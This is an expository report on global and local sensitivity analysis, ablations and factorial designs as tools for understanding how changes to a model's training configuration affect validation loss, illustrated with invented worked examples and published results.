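# Global sensitivity analysis and design of experiments as maps of counterfactual dependence

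## Asking how an outcome would change if a setting changed

Sensitivity analysis studies how a system's output responds to its inputs. Design of experiments, an older subject, concerns which trials to run to answer such questions. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, write that sensitivity analysis grew out of design of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers let researchers run simulations repeatedly. Hydrologists, nuclear-safety engineers and economists use it on their models, and the European Union requires it in policy assessment. Scholbeck and colleagues think machine-learning researchers should use it too, because training a model is also a system with inputs and an output. They argue that these researchers have been reinventing older methods under new names.

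An overseer is a person responsible for approving, changing or stopping a system that others built. Suppose an AI agent, a program that writes and tests code largely by itself, gives her a recipe for training a language model. The model trains and the results look good, but she did not make the choices in the recipe and may not know why the agent made them. She would like to halve the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model), drop a data source whose licence looks doubtful, or delete forty lines of code that nobody can explain, and she wants to know what would happen if she did.

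The recipe is a *training configuration*, the full set of choices that define how a model is trained, including architecture, optimiser, data, schedule, reward signals and code. A *factor* is one choice that an experimenter varies, and its *levels* are the values it takes. A learning rate might have the levels 0.0001 and 0.0003, and a data filter the levels "on" and "off". A *run* is one training of a model under one configuration and one *seed*, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The *outcome* is whatever the experimenter measures afterwards, usually validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.

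The *response surface* is the function that gives the outcome for every configuration in the space. Scholbeck and colleagues write it as a function c that takes a configuration λ and returns an estimate of the trained model's error on new data. In most cases that matter, nobody has a formula for c, and finding its value at a single point requires a training run. Some factors are numbers, some are categories, and some exist only when another factor has a particular level, as a momentum coefficient does only when the optimiser uses momentum. The space is also very large, with twenty factors at two levels each giving 1,048,576 configurations.

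### Counterfactual dependence

The overseer's question is a counterfactual. An outcome *counterfactually depends* on a factor if it would have been different had someone set the factor differently. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his definition: an event e causally depends on a distinct event c when e would occur if c occurred and would not occur if c did not.

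That version suits events that happen or don't. Loss is a matter of degree, and a loss of 3.86 is partly luck, since the same configuration with another seed would end at a slightly different value. Lewis later dealt with chance by asking whether, without c, the probability of e would have been much lower. In his example, someone turns a dial that makes a bomb wired to a Geiger counter more likely to explode, and it explodes. Turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Likewise, "the filter lowered the loss" has to mean that the filter shifted the distribution of losses over many seeds, and the natural height for the response surface is the mean of that distribution.

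To ask how the loss would have changed at a higher learning rate, we keep everything up to the moment of the change as it was and alter the learning rate there. Suppose the agent uses low learning rates for large models and higher ones for small models. If the actual run trained a large model, the counterfactual run does too. Someone might instead reason that if the learning rate had been higher, the agent must have been training a small model, and so the loss would have been worse. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking and excluded it.

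James Woodward, a philosopher of science, turned this into an account of explanation, most fully in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, to explain an outcome is to be able to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, this requires a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C, which together imply the actual value of E. The generalisation must also give the value E would have had if C had been different. For example, Coulomb's law gives the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire, and also what the strength would be if the wire were a loop or a flat sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

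The test also rules out explanations that merely sound good. A man who takes contraceptive pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them. Similarly, an agent's note may credit a low loss to a clever setting that made no difference, and reading the note more carefully will not show whether the setting mattered.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a formula in which a plant's height is a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it gets, plus an error term. They count it as explanatory, "but only minimally so". A theory of plant physiology would give a deeper explanation, because it would still hold in conditions where the formula failed. Most of what designed experiments show about training is explanatory in the same minimal way as the plant formula. That is often enough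 for deciding whether to delete forty lines of code, because the decision depends on what the deletion would do. The lack of a mechanism becomes a problem when she wants to apply the results outside the conditions of the experiment.

### Setting a factor and finding it set

Her organisation may already have a log of several hundred past runs, but comparing those runs may not show how changing a setting would affect the outcome. Suppose runs with a certain data filter have lower loss on average. If engineers switched the filter on only after they moved to larger models, those runs could have lower loss even if the filter had no effect.

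The textbook case is the barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because air pressure drives both, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when one *observes* that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone *sets* X to x, overriding whatever normally determines X. The two probabilities differ for the barometer and the storm, and only the second is relevant to the overseer's question.

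More logs of the same kind need not help, and a little algebra shows why. Let X be model size, Y the number of training steps and Z the loss, and suppose that

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V stand for everything unmeasured. Putting the first line into the second gives

Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V)

Someone could replace the second line with this new one and get a rival theory in which steps have no effect on loss and some unmeasured factor moves both. The rival implies exactly the same correlations among size, steps and loss. The two theories disagree only about what would happen if someone trained the same model for longer, and one way to test this is to do so. The statistician George Box made the general point in a remark reproduced by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive. He said that passively watching a system will not reveal how it responds to interference, so the experimenter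 has to disturb it. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, wrote that a regression fitted to "happenstance data", which accumulate without a plan, may still predict future values well but may also be "totally misleading" about causes.

Woodward and Hitchcock set four conditions for an *intervention* on X with respect to an outcome Y. The intervention alone must determine X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. A controlled experiment tries to approximate this. Doing so is easier in model training because an experimenter can copy a configuration exactly, change one line and run it again, which nobody can do with a patient or a field of wheat. Logged runs can also qualify if nobody chose the settings by judgement, as in random search, where a program samples configurations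 at random and trains a model with each one.

The bypass condition still causes problems. Suppose the overseer doubles the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update, and holds the total amount of text constant. The number of updates then halves, so any change in loss combines the effect of larger batches with the effect of fewer updates. Philosophers distinguish the *total* effect of a change, through every route, from its *direct* effect, with the other variables held fixed. The two can differ greatly, and if the effects through different routes cancel, the total effect is zero even though the direct effect is not. Neither is the correct measure in general, but if the text budget is fixed, the total effect is the change she will get.

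### When two changes do not add up

So far each question has involved a single change. Here is an invented example with two, in validation loss:

| | Without change B | With change B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without change A** | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| **With change A** | 3.86 | 3.88 |

Change A alone improves on the baseline by 0.04, and change B alone by 0.03. Adding the separate gains predicts 3.90 − 0.07 = 3.83 for the two together. The run with both gives 3.88. The gap between what happened and what addition predicts is the *interaction*:

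3.88 − 3.86 − 3.87 + 3.90 = +0.05

An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Change A lowers the loss by 0.04 without change B but raises it by 0.01 with B in place. The difference between these effects is +0.05, and comparing B's effects with and without A gives the same number. Because lower loss is better, the positive sign means that the two changes together perform worse than the sum of their separate effects would predict.

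An overseer who receives the finished configuration can reach the opposite conclusion from the agent about both changes. The agent added each change separately to the original configuration, at 3.90, and found both helpful. The configuration it delivers has both changes and scores 3.88. When the overseer tests each change by removing it, removing A gives 3.87 and removing B gives 3.86, so both look slightly harmful. Neither is mistaken, because they tested the same changes against different backgrounds. This is why the philosophers' definition of a causal effect specifies the circumstances in which the change takes place.

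Interactions can also hide a factor's effect entirely. In genetics, a second gene complex sometimes becomes active only if the first fails. The trait then survives when the first is knocked out, so the first appears to have no role. To see its role, a geneticist has to disable the second complex and then vary the first. Similarly, if a configuration has two safeguards against numerical overflow, deleting either one might change nothing, even though deleting both would ruin the run.

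Seed noise affects an interaction more than a single comparison, because the interaction is calculated from four runs instead of two. If the loss of each run varies independently with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, and the interaction has one of 2s. With s at 0.02, the 0.05 above would be weak evidence of an interaction.

### What makes it a map

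The table has four cells and four runs, so every outcome in it was measured, though with some noise. With a million possible configurations and only sixty runs, almost every configuration goes untested. In these methods, a "map" of counterfactual dependence is therefore a finite set of runs plus assumptions used to estimate the outcomes of the configurations that weren't run.

Results at a few settings do not determine the outcome at other settings without further assumptions. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with Galileo's law of falling bodies, which ties the height of a drop to the square of the time it takes. To the height h they add a product of terms, (h − h₀)(h − h₁) and so on, one for each of several chosen heights. At those heights the product is zero and the altered law agrees with Galileo's, but at every other height it is wrong. An experimenter who had dropped objects from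 only the chosen heights could not tell the two laws apart from the data. She rejects the altered one because she assumes that the relationship does not wiggle like that between her measurements. Someone who tries three learning rates and draws a curve through the losses makes the same assumption, usually without writing it down. Experimenters with many factors typically also assume that interactions among three or more of them are small enough to ignore.

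A map of counterfactual dependence also holds only over a limited range of settings. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension, holds until someone stretches the spring so far that it breaks. Woodward uses the term range of *invariance* for the set of interventions under which a relationship continues to hold. A smooth curve of loss against learning rate has such a range, because training diverges once the learning rate passes some value.

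People consult such maps with different questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

To find out whether small adjustments would upset this configuration, the overseer can use *local* sensitivity analysis, which measures how the outcome responds to changes in one factor around a single point while the other factors stay fixed. It suits numerical settings, but not a filter that is either on or off, because such a filter can't be adjusted by a small amount.

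Global sensitivity analysis suits an analyst who is not tied to the delivered configuration and wants to know which of its factors deserve attention at all. It varies the factors together over whole ranges and often reports each factor's share of the variation in the outcome. Someone must first choose the ranges and the probabilities of the values within them. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that global sensitivity, unlike local sensitivity, has no single definition, so two sound methods may rank the same factors differently.

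Suppose a researcher wants to know how the outcome would change if she dropped a doubtful data source and kept everything else the same. The answer is the difference between the response surface's values at the two configurations, which has a sign and a size. She can estimate it by running a few seeds of each configuration, without a sensitivity map. Even if she already has a map, it may not show the effect of a particular change. For example, it may attribute most of the variation in loss to the learning rate over the range 0.00001 to 0.01 because training fails at the top of that range and is very slow at the bottom, while halving the rate from 0.0003 hardly changes the loss.

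## Local sensitivity and changing one setting at a time

The basic local measure is the partial derivative. For a factor λ₁, such as the learning rate, it is the limit, as h shrinks towards zero, of

[c(λ₁ + h) − c(λ₁)] / h

with every other factor fixed. This is the slope of the response surface at one configuration in the direction of one factor. Used as a prediction, it implies that a small change h in the factor will change the outcome by about h times the slope.

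Slopes have units, so their raw sizes are a poor guide to importance. Suppose the loss is 3.86 and the slope for the learning rate is 200 at a learning rate of 0.0003. Suppose also that the slope for dropout (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) is 0.5 at a dropout of 0.1. The learning rate is not 400 times as important, since nobody would raise it by a whole unit. A common remedy is the *elasticity*, (λ₁/c) × ∂c/∂λ₁, which gives the percentage change in the outcome for a one per cent change in the factor. The elasticities are about 0.016 for the learning rate and 0.013 for dropout, so the two factors matter almost equally. Elasticity is uninformative for a factor whose current value is zero, because the formula returns zero whatever the slope. Another remedy multiplies the slope by the factor's standard deviation and divides by the outcome's. This works at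 zero, but the analyst has to decide how widely the factor varies, so the measure is no longer purely local.

Seed noise makes it hard to estimate a slope from training runs. Raising the learning rate by a tenth, to 0.00033, should raise the loss by 0.006. If seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.028, nearly five times the effect. Reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.003 would take about ninety runs at each setting. A smaller step would require even more runs, because the effect would shrink while the noise stayed the same.

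Using the same seed for both runs removes the noise only if training responds smoothly to the change. Suppose the loss curve is shaped like a bowl, with a ripple of amplitude 0.001 that repeats every time the learning rate changes by a millionth. The ripple is too small to matter for the loss itself, but its slope reaches about 6,000, thirty times the slope of 200 that the experimenter is trying to measure. A derivative taken at one point would mostly reflect the ripple.

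### Differentiating through a training run

In principle, a computer can calculate the slope by differentiating through training, which is a long chain of arithmetic, instead of estimating it from separate runs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this for models with up to two billion parameters in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They write z for the list of numerical settings of interest, A(z) for the model that training produces, and φ for a measurement on that model, such as validation loss. The *metagradient* is the list of partial derivatives of φ(A(z)) with respect to each entry of z.

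A setting can influence every step of training, and each influence passes through all later steps before it reaches the final model. The metagradient is therefore a sum over steps, where each term is how much the setting moves the model's state at that step multiplied by how much moving that state changes the final outcome. The computer finds the second factor by working backwards from the last step, so it needs the training states in reverse order. Storing them all takes too much space. REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and re-creates the others by repeating parts of the run. This takes as much computation as 1 + logₖ(T) training runs, where T is the number of steps and k is a constant the user picks. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is five runs, plus the backward computation.

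Changing settings one at a time takes at least one extra run per setting, whereas the metagradient covers all of them together. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose data for fine-tuning a small language model, Gemma-2B, treating the number of times each of 270,679 examples appeared as a setting. The chosen data gave 1.5 points more accuracy on a reasoning benchmark than training on all the data, and 1.3 points more on a knowledge benchmark. In principle, the overseer with a doubtful data source could add up the metagradient's entries for its documents. But each entry describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a document's weight, and she wants to remove the documents altogether.

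Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often gave infinite metagradients, which were useless for optimisation. They attributed this to a rough response surface and devised a test for roughness that takes little compute. The experimenter trains the model at settings z, then at z plus a small step in some direction, then at z plus two such steps. For each of the model's weights, she checks whether the second step moved it the same way as the first. She then averages the results, counting weights that moved further more heavily, to get a score between −1 and 1. A high score means that training responds smoothly in that direction. Standard routines for a small image classifier scored poorly. A wider network, a different position for the normalisation layers and a smaller final output improved the score but slightly reduced accuracy.

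The derivative then belongs to the modified routine, while the overseer may care about the original. In one of their experiments, they used metagradients to corrupt 2.5 per cent of the training images so as to do as much damage as possible, and accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent. Training a standard routine with the same corrupted images cut its accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. So the smooth routine was a roughly correct guide to the standard one, where the drop was about a quarter smaller.

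They also started from a flat learning-rate schedule and, in 50 metagradient steps, matched the best schedule from a grid search over more than 1,000 schedules. But they advise against using the method to tune a handful of well-studied settings, partly because metagradient steps, unlike grid search runs, can't be done in parallel. The method also requires deterministic training, so the result holds for one seed, and an on-off setting must first be turned into a continuous weight.

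### How rough the surface is

The roughness can be extreme at the edge of stable training. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained tiny networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, varying the learning rate of each of the two layers over a grid. He coloured each grid point by whether the loss converged or blew up, then zoomed in on the border about fifty times, doubling the magnification each time. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude. Two pairs of learning rates that agree to many decimal places can therefore lie on opposite sides of the border. The pattern appeared in all six conditions he tried, including training on random batches of data, which he had expected to blur it.

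*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (Liu, 2024) shows that adding ripples to a parabola can make the border between learning rates that work and those that diverge fractal. Liu ran gradient descent on a single number x with the loss x² + ε cos(2πx/λ), where ε is the amplitude of the ripples and λ their wavelength. Two runs with slightly different learning rates step to slightly different values of x, but the slopes there may be very different because of the ripples, so the runs separate. The loss is convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere, until ε/λ² reaches 1/(2π²), about 0.05, where its second derivative first touches zero. Liu found an ordinary border below that value and a fractal one around it.

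The evidence from language models is similar but milder. In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 95,973 parameters to predict characters in Shakespeare. He varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else, and found a stable region whose border looked equally intricate at every magnification. The border's box-count dimension, which measures how much of the plane it fills, ranged from 1.54 to 1.98, compared with 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a completely filled area. Some of this intricacy may come from how he classified the runs. He counted a run as converged only if its late losses met three fixed cutoffs, so runs near a cutoff could switch category without ending very differently.

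In a simpler problem there are proofs. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied gradient descent as it searches for two vectors u and v whose inner product equals a target number y. With N = |u|² + |v|² at the start, they prove that for almost every starting point descent reaches a solution when the learning rate is below the smaller of

1/|y| and 8 / (N + √(N² − 16y(u·v − y)))

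and fails above it. For the target 1 and the starting numbers 3 and 1, the limit is about 0.44. At the limit, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can lead to a solution with weights of any size. Every solution fits the target perfectly, so an experimenter who measured only the loss would see no sensitivity at all among these solutions, though the models differ a great deal. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the border itself fractal.

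This matters more because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the best settings typically lie near the edge of instability. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) argues, based on a network that reads handwritten digits, that learning works best around the point where runs begin to depend sensitively on their initial weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that learning was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, inside the unstable region.

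That last result is an average over many initial weights, and the average time to learn has a clear minimum. The fractal pictures instead hold the initial weights fixed. If the border falls in a slightly different place for each seed, averaging over seeds should turn it into a gradual rise in the probability of failure. The response surface, which is the mean over seeds, may therefore be much smoother than the picture for any single seed.

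Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, have the best evidence that it is. They argue that near the best settings x* the mean outcome is roughly a quadratic:

c(x) ≈ c(x*) + ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*)

Here H is the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how steeply the outcome worsens as each factor moves away from its best value, and its other entries measure interactions between factors. There is no slope term because the slope at an optimum is zero in every direction. In a well-tuned configuration, every partial derivative can therefore be close to zero even if the optimum lies in a narrow valley, where moving a factor far enough would ruin the run.

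Lourie and colleagues could not inspect the surface directly in six or eight dimensions, so they tested an implication of its being quadratic. With d effective factors and no noise, the share of randomly chosen configurations with a loss below y should grow in proportion to (y − c(x*)) raised to the power d/2. They added normally distributed seed noise to this formula and compared it with 1,024 runs in each of three settings. It closely fitted the best 44 per cent of results for a language model with 33 million parameters, 57 per cent for a fine-tuned text classifier and 34 per cent for an image classifier. They also retrained eight of the image configurations 128 times each. The noise was close to normal for all but the worst, and its size approached a constant as the configurations improved.

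The test is indirect, because differently shaped surfaces can produce the same spread of scores. The language-model runs also varied only six numerical settings, including the learning rate and dropout, so they don't show how the surface behaves when someone swaps an architecture or deletes code. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports a similar picture using a different method, with fairly smooth surfaces, a broad plateau of good configurations and, in some cases, a few dozen shallow local optima. For an overseer making a modest change to a numerical setting, the smooth picture is probably the better guide, as long as she measures a step of practical size over several seeds and the configuration isn't already close to diverging.

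### Adding a part and taking it away

Most of the changes the analyst is considering are not small, so the usual tool is the one-at-a-time test. She runs a baseline, then changes one factor, runs again, and restores that factor before changing the next. With k factors this takes k + 1 runs. When the change removes a component, machine-learning researchers call the test an *ablation*. The output doesn't need to vary smoothly with the factors, because the test compares two configurations that were actually run and assumes nothing about those in between.

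The weakness of a one-at-a-time test is that its result depends on the baseline. In the four-number example, A helps by 0.04 when added to the original configuration but hurts by 0.01 when tested by removing it from the finished one. With twenty on-off factors, the other nineteen can be set in 524,288 ways, and a one-at-a-time test measures A against only one of them.

Papers often report a third kind of table, in which changes are added one after another and each is credited with the improvement it makes at that point. In the example, adding A first gives A a gain of 0.04 and B a loss of 0.02. Adding B first gives B a gain of 0.03 and A a loss of 0.01. The total is a gain of 0.02 either way. The table always adds up, which makes it look more informative than it is, but the split between A and B depends on which one someone happened to add first.

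Noise adds another problem because all k comparisons use the same baseline run. If a lucky seed makes that run score 0.02 too well, every change looks 0.02 worse than it is, and an agent could discard ten useful changes as a result. The fix that takes the least compute is to run the baseline with extra seeds before adding seeds anywhere else.

### The corners of the cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, describe one-at-a-time testing as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature, and offer a geometric proof that it is inefficient. Rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible configurations fill a cube with sides of length 1, and put the baseline at the centre. A one-at-a-time test moves along one axis at a time, so none of its points is further than ½ from the centre. They all lie within a ball of radius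 ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. With k factors the ball's volume, as a share of the cube's, is

π^(k/2) / (Γ(k/2 + 1) × 2^k)

where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions.

| Factors | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.000000025 |

The rest of the volume is towards the corners, where several factors are far from their baseline values at once. With ten factors, a corner is 1.58 from the centre, more than three times as far as any point the test can reach. Saltelli (2016) says the test leaves 99.75 per cent of possible combinations unexplored, and calls this a state of total blindness about what the model does when all its factors can move.

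That is too strong in general, because no finite set of runs covers any of the cube's volume, and neither do the axes. A set of runs should be judged by whether it can be used to predict the outcome elsewhere. If the factors don't interact, the change at a corner is the sum of the changes along the axes, so 2k + 1 noiseless runs (the baseline and one at each end of every axis) predict every corner exactly. The shrinking ball shows how much of the space depends on the assumption of no interactions, which no run in a one-at-a-time test can check. Morris's method, covered later in the report, partly fixes this by repeating the test from many starting points.

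The argument also fits problems with several uncertain inputs, such as some flood models, better than it fits training configurations. In a flood model, the true values could lie anywhere in the cube, including a corner. In a training configuration, settings such as the learning rate are known because the agent chose them. An overseer who wants to make one change to the delivered configuration has little use for the corners, but she needs them if she plans to change six settings together or wants to say which factors matter in general.

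### Searching by single changes

Daniel Frey, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has defended changing one factor at a time on different grounds. In his version, described in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the baseline moves. The experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves and reverts it if the result gets worse, then changes the next factor, starting from the resulting settings. She stops after trying every factor once. An agent that edits a training script and keeps only the edits that lower the loss does much the same.

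In the example, the adaptive search starts at 3.90, tries A, gets 3.86 and keeps it. It then tries B, gets 3.88 and reverts. After three runs, it ends at 3.86, the best of the four configurations. An ordinary one-at-a-time test also takes three runs, but it finds that A and B each help, which would lead the experimenter to combine them and end at 3.88. The adaptive search does better because it tries B with A already in place, so the interaction affects the decision without being estimated. It can still miss the best configuration. If it had tried B first, it would have kept B, rejected A and stopped at 3.87.

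Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, used 66 outcomes from 27 published experiments, in which researchers had run every combination of the factors, to simulate the adaptive search and compare it with orthogonal arrays, which are balanced sets of runs fixed in advance. They mapped the expected gain against experimental error and interaction strength. The search captures a large share of the available improvement when error is small relative to the factors' effects, and it outperforms small fixed designs when interactions are considerable. Frey (2008), in *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, adds that the search is likely to exploit two-factor interactions, especially large ones. Frey and Sudarsanam (2008), in *An Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Method for Robust Parameter Design*, report that a version of the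 method reached, on average, more than 80 per cent of the potential improvement in four case studies on making products robust to varying conditions.

None of this evidence comes from training neural networks, where the condition about noise is a serious one. If the noise from seeds is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the search wrongly rejects A about 8 per cent of the time and wrongly keeps B after A about 24 per cent of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.005, it wrongly keeps B after A about 0.2 per cent of the time. The rule also keeps some changes that scored well only because of a lucky seed, so the final configuration will tend to score worse than recorded when retrained.

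Even when a search works perfectly, its user learns little about the factors. Frey's own teaching material, *Experiments* (2010), lists promoting understanding and refining the product as separate roles for experiments, and the two roles call for different runs. To improve the configuration, the user only needs to know which of two results is better at each step. After trying A and then B, the user has no reason to run B without A, because the search can't reach that configuration in its next move.

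Suppose the overseer has to remove A from the delivered configuration because of its licence. The loss goes back up to 3.90. Adding B at the same time would have given 3.87, but the log contains only one run with B, and in that run B raised the loss.

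## Full factorial designs and how they reveal interactions

The agent's log has no run with B but not A. A *full factorial design* would have included one, because it tests every combination of the factors' levels. For k factors at two levels each, that takes 2ᵏ runs, so A and B need four runs, three factors need eight and ten need 1,024.

The idea comes from farming. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) set out principles for crop trials that he had developed at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In a passage that his colleague Frank Yates later quoted, he rejected the maxim that an experimenter should ask Nature one question at a time, because Nature, if asked only one, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed".

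*Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) gives a practical reason to vary factors together. Suppose one researcher looks for the best variety of a crop while another looks for the best fertiliser. The fertiliser researcher has to choose a variety to grow, and three years later the variety researcher announces a better one. Nobody then knows whether the fertiliser results hold for the new variety. The variety results are also in doubt, because those trials used a level of fertiliser that is no longer recommended. Similarly, an agent that tunes the learning rate for one architecture and then switches to another doesn't know whether that rate still works best.

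### Eight runs and seven contrasts

Suppose the recipe has a third change, C, and someone runs all eight combinations with one seed each. The four losses without C come from the earlier example, and the other four are also invented.

| Changes in place | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 3.90 |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 3.86 |
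| B | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 3.87 |
| A, B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 3.88 |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 3.84 |
| A, C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 3.78 |
| B, C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 3.80 |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 3.81 |
| **Contrast** | −0.020 | −0.005 | −0.070 | +0.030 | −0.005 | 0.000 | +0.005 | |

A plus under A, B or C means that the change is in place. The signs under AB are the products of the signs under A and B, so AB has a plus where both changes are in place or neither is. The other columns work the same way.

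A *contrast* is the average of the four losses with a plus in the column, minus the average of the four with a minus. For A and for AB the sums are

A = (3.86 + 3.88 + 3.78 + 3.81)/4 − (3.90 + 3.87 + 3.84 + 3.80)/4 = −0.02
AB = (3.90 + 3.88 + 3.84 + 3.81)/4 − (3.86 + 3.87 + 3.78 + 3.80)/4 = +0.03

A's contrast is its *main effect*, the change in loss from switching A on, averaged over the settings of B and C. In the table's four pairs of runs that differ only in A, the loss changes by −0.04, +0.01, −0.06 and +0.01. A lowers the loss in both pairs without B and raises it in both pairs with B, and the AB contrast measures this dependence of A's effect on B.

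All three main effects are negative, so someone who read only those would switch on all three factors and get 3.81. The run with only A and C on did better, at 3.78.

The contrasts also give the effect of A in any one configuration. With B and C both off, it is

A − AB − AC + ABC = −0.020 − 0.030 + 0.005 + 0.005 = −0.040

and with both on, where every sign is a plus, it is +0.010. Together with the overall average, the seven contrasts hold exactly the same information as the eight losses. They only sort it differently, by how many factors have to move together to produce each part.

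### What the design gains in precision

Every contrast uses all eight runs, comparing the average of four with the average of the other four. If losses vary independently from run to run with variance s², each average has variance s²/4, so the eight runs estimate each of the three main effects with variance s²/2.

To match that precision, a one-at-a-time test needs four baseline runs and four runs with each change, or 16 in total. Using six baseline runs and three with each change would reduce the total to 15. With k factors and equal numbers of runs per configuration, the one-at-a-time test needs (k + 1)/2 times as many runs as the factorial design. Yates described each plot in a factorial trial with two treatments as "used twice over".

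The comparison is fair only if the two methods estimate the same quantity. A one-at-a-time test estimates A's effect at the baseline, while the factorial design estimates its average effect over four backgrounds. In the table, these effects are −0.04 and −0.02. If the overseer wants A's effect in one particular configuration and is unwilling to assume anything about interactions, only two of the eight runs measure it directly. Their difference has a variance of 2s², four times that of the main effect. Using all eight runs on that pair, four each, would reduce the variance to s²/2. Yates conceded that when varieties respond differently to fertiliser, a factorial trial measures the response of the chosen variety less accurately than a trial of that variety alone. In return, the factorial trial protects the experimenter against having tested the wrong variety.

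Yates also warned against very complex factorial designs where accidents are likely, because a failed plot upsets the balance of the whole comparison. In training, the usual accident is a run that diverges. If the run with A, B and C ends with no usable loss, none of the seven contrasts can be calculated as above, because each one uses that run's loss.

### Why interactions are harder to detect

Four of the eight runs give an estimate of A's effect without B, and the other four give an estimate of its effect with B. Each estimate is a difference between two averages of two runs and has variance s². The difference between the two estimates has variance 2s², so its standard error is 1.41s, twice the 0.71s for A's main effect.

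In one of Yates's own experiments, six plots of peas without fertiliser yielded a total of 317.3 pounds. The total was 365.1 with nitrogen alone, 307.5 with potash alone and 327.1 with both, so nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. By Yates's error estimate, the average of these two responses, 33.7, has a standard error of about 9.6, and the difference between them, 28.2, has one of about 19. Only the average was statistically significant, meaning too far from zero to put down to chance, and Yates recommended using it. But he noted that if the interaction was real, an experimenter who had tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have dismissed nitrogen as nearly useless.

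The statistician Jerzy Neyman raised the same difficulty in the published discussion of the paper. He pointed out that factorial experiments would estimate interactions with low precision, according to VSNi's *The rule of three*, a history of the Rothamsted statisticians.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for when the difference between A's effects with and without B is half as large as A's main effect. That difference also has twice the standard error, so it is four times harder to tell from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so making up a factor of four takes 16 times as many runs.

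Gelman calculates that an experiment with 80 per cent *power* for the main effect, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the effect is real, has 10 per cent power for the interaction. Interactions that do come out significant and in the right direction are, on average, estimated at more than three times their true size. An agent that tests many pairs of changes and reports the significant interactions would therefore exaggerate them.

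The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect, which Gelman presents as a reasonable default for psychology and medicine. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions by whether the effect weakens, disappears or reverses. In each row below, A's main effect is a gain of 0.02 in loss, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Detecting the main effect with 80 per cent power takes about 32 runs.

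| Gain from A without B | Gain from A with B | Difference | Runs to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 502 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 126 |
| 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 32 |
| 0.050 | −0.010 | 0.060 | 14 |

The bottom row is the worked example, where the reversal is easier to detect than the main effect. The interactions that take hundreds of runs to detect are those that change how much A helps but not whether to use it.

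### Reading a published interaction

The worked example's AB contrast was +0.03, half the 0.06 difference in the table, because it follows Yates's definition of the interaction as half the difference between A's effect with B and its effect without B. Most texts on factorial designs use this definition. Yates chose it because all the contrasts then have the same standard error, and because adding and subtracting them gives the effect in any single configuration. The equal standard errors don't make interactions easier to detect, since halving the difference also halves its standard error.

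In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with selected combinations of five published changes, using two seeds for each combination. The largest interaction contrast was 0.0122, which Sengupta explains means that one change alters the other's benefit by about 0.024. Readers who mistake the contrast for the full change in benefit will underestimate interactions by a factor of two.

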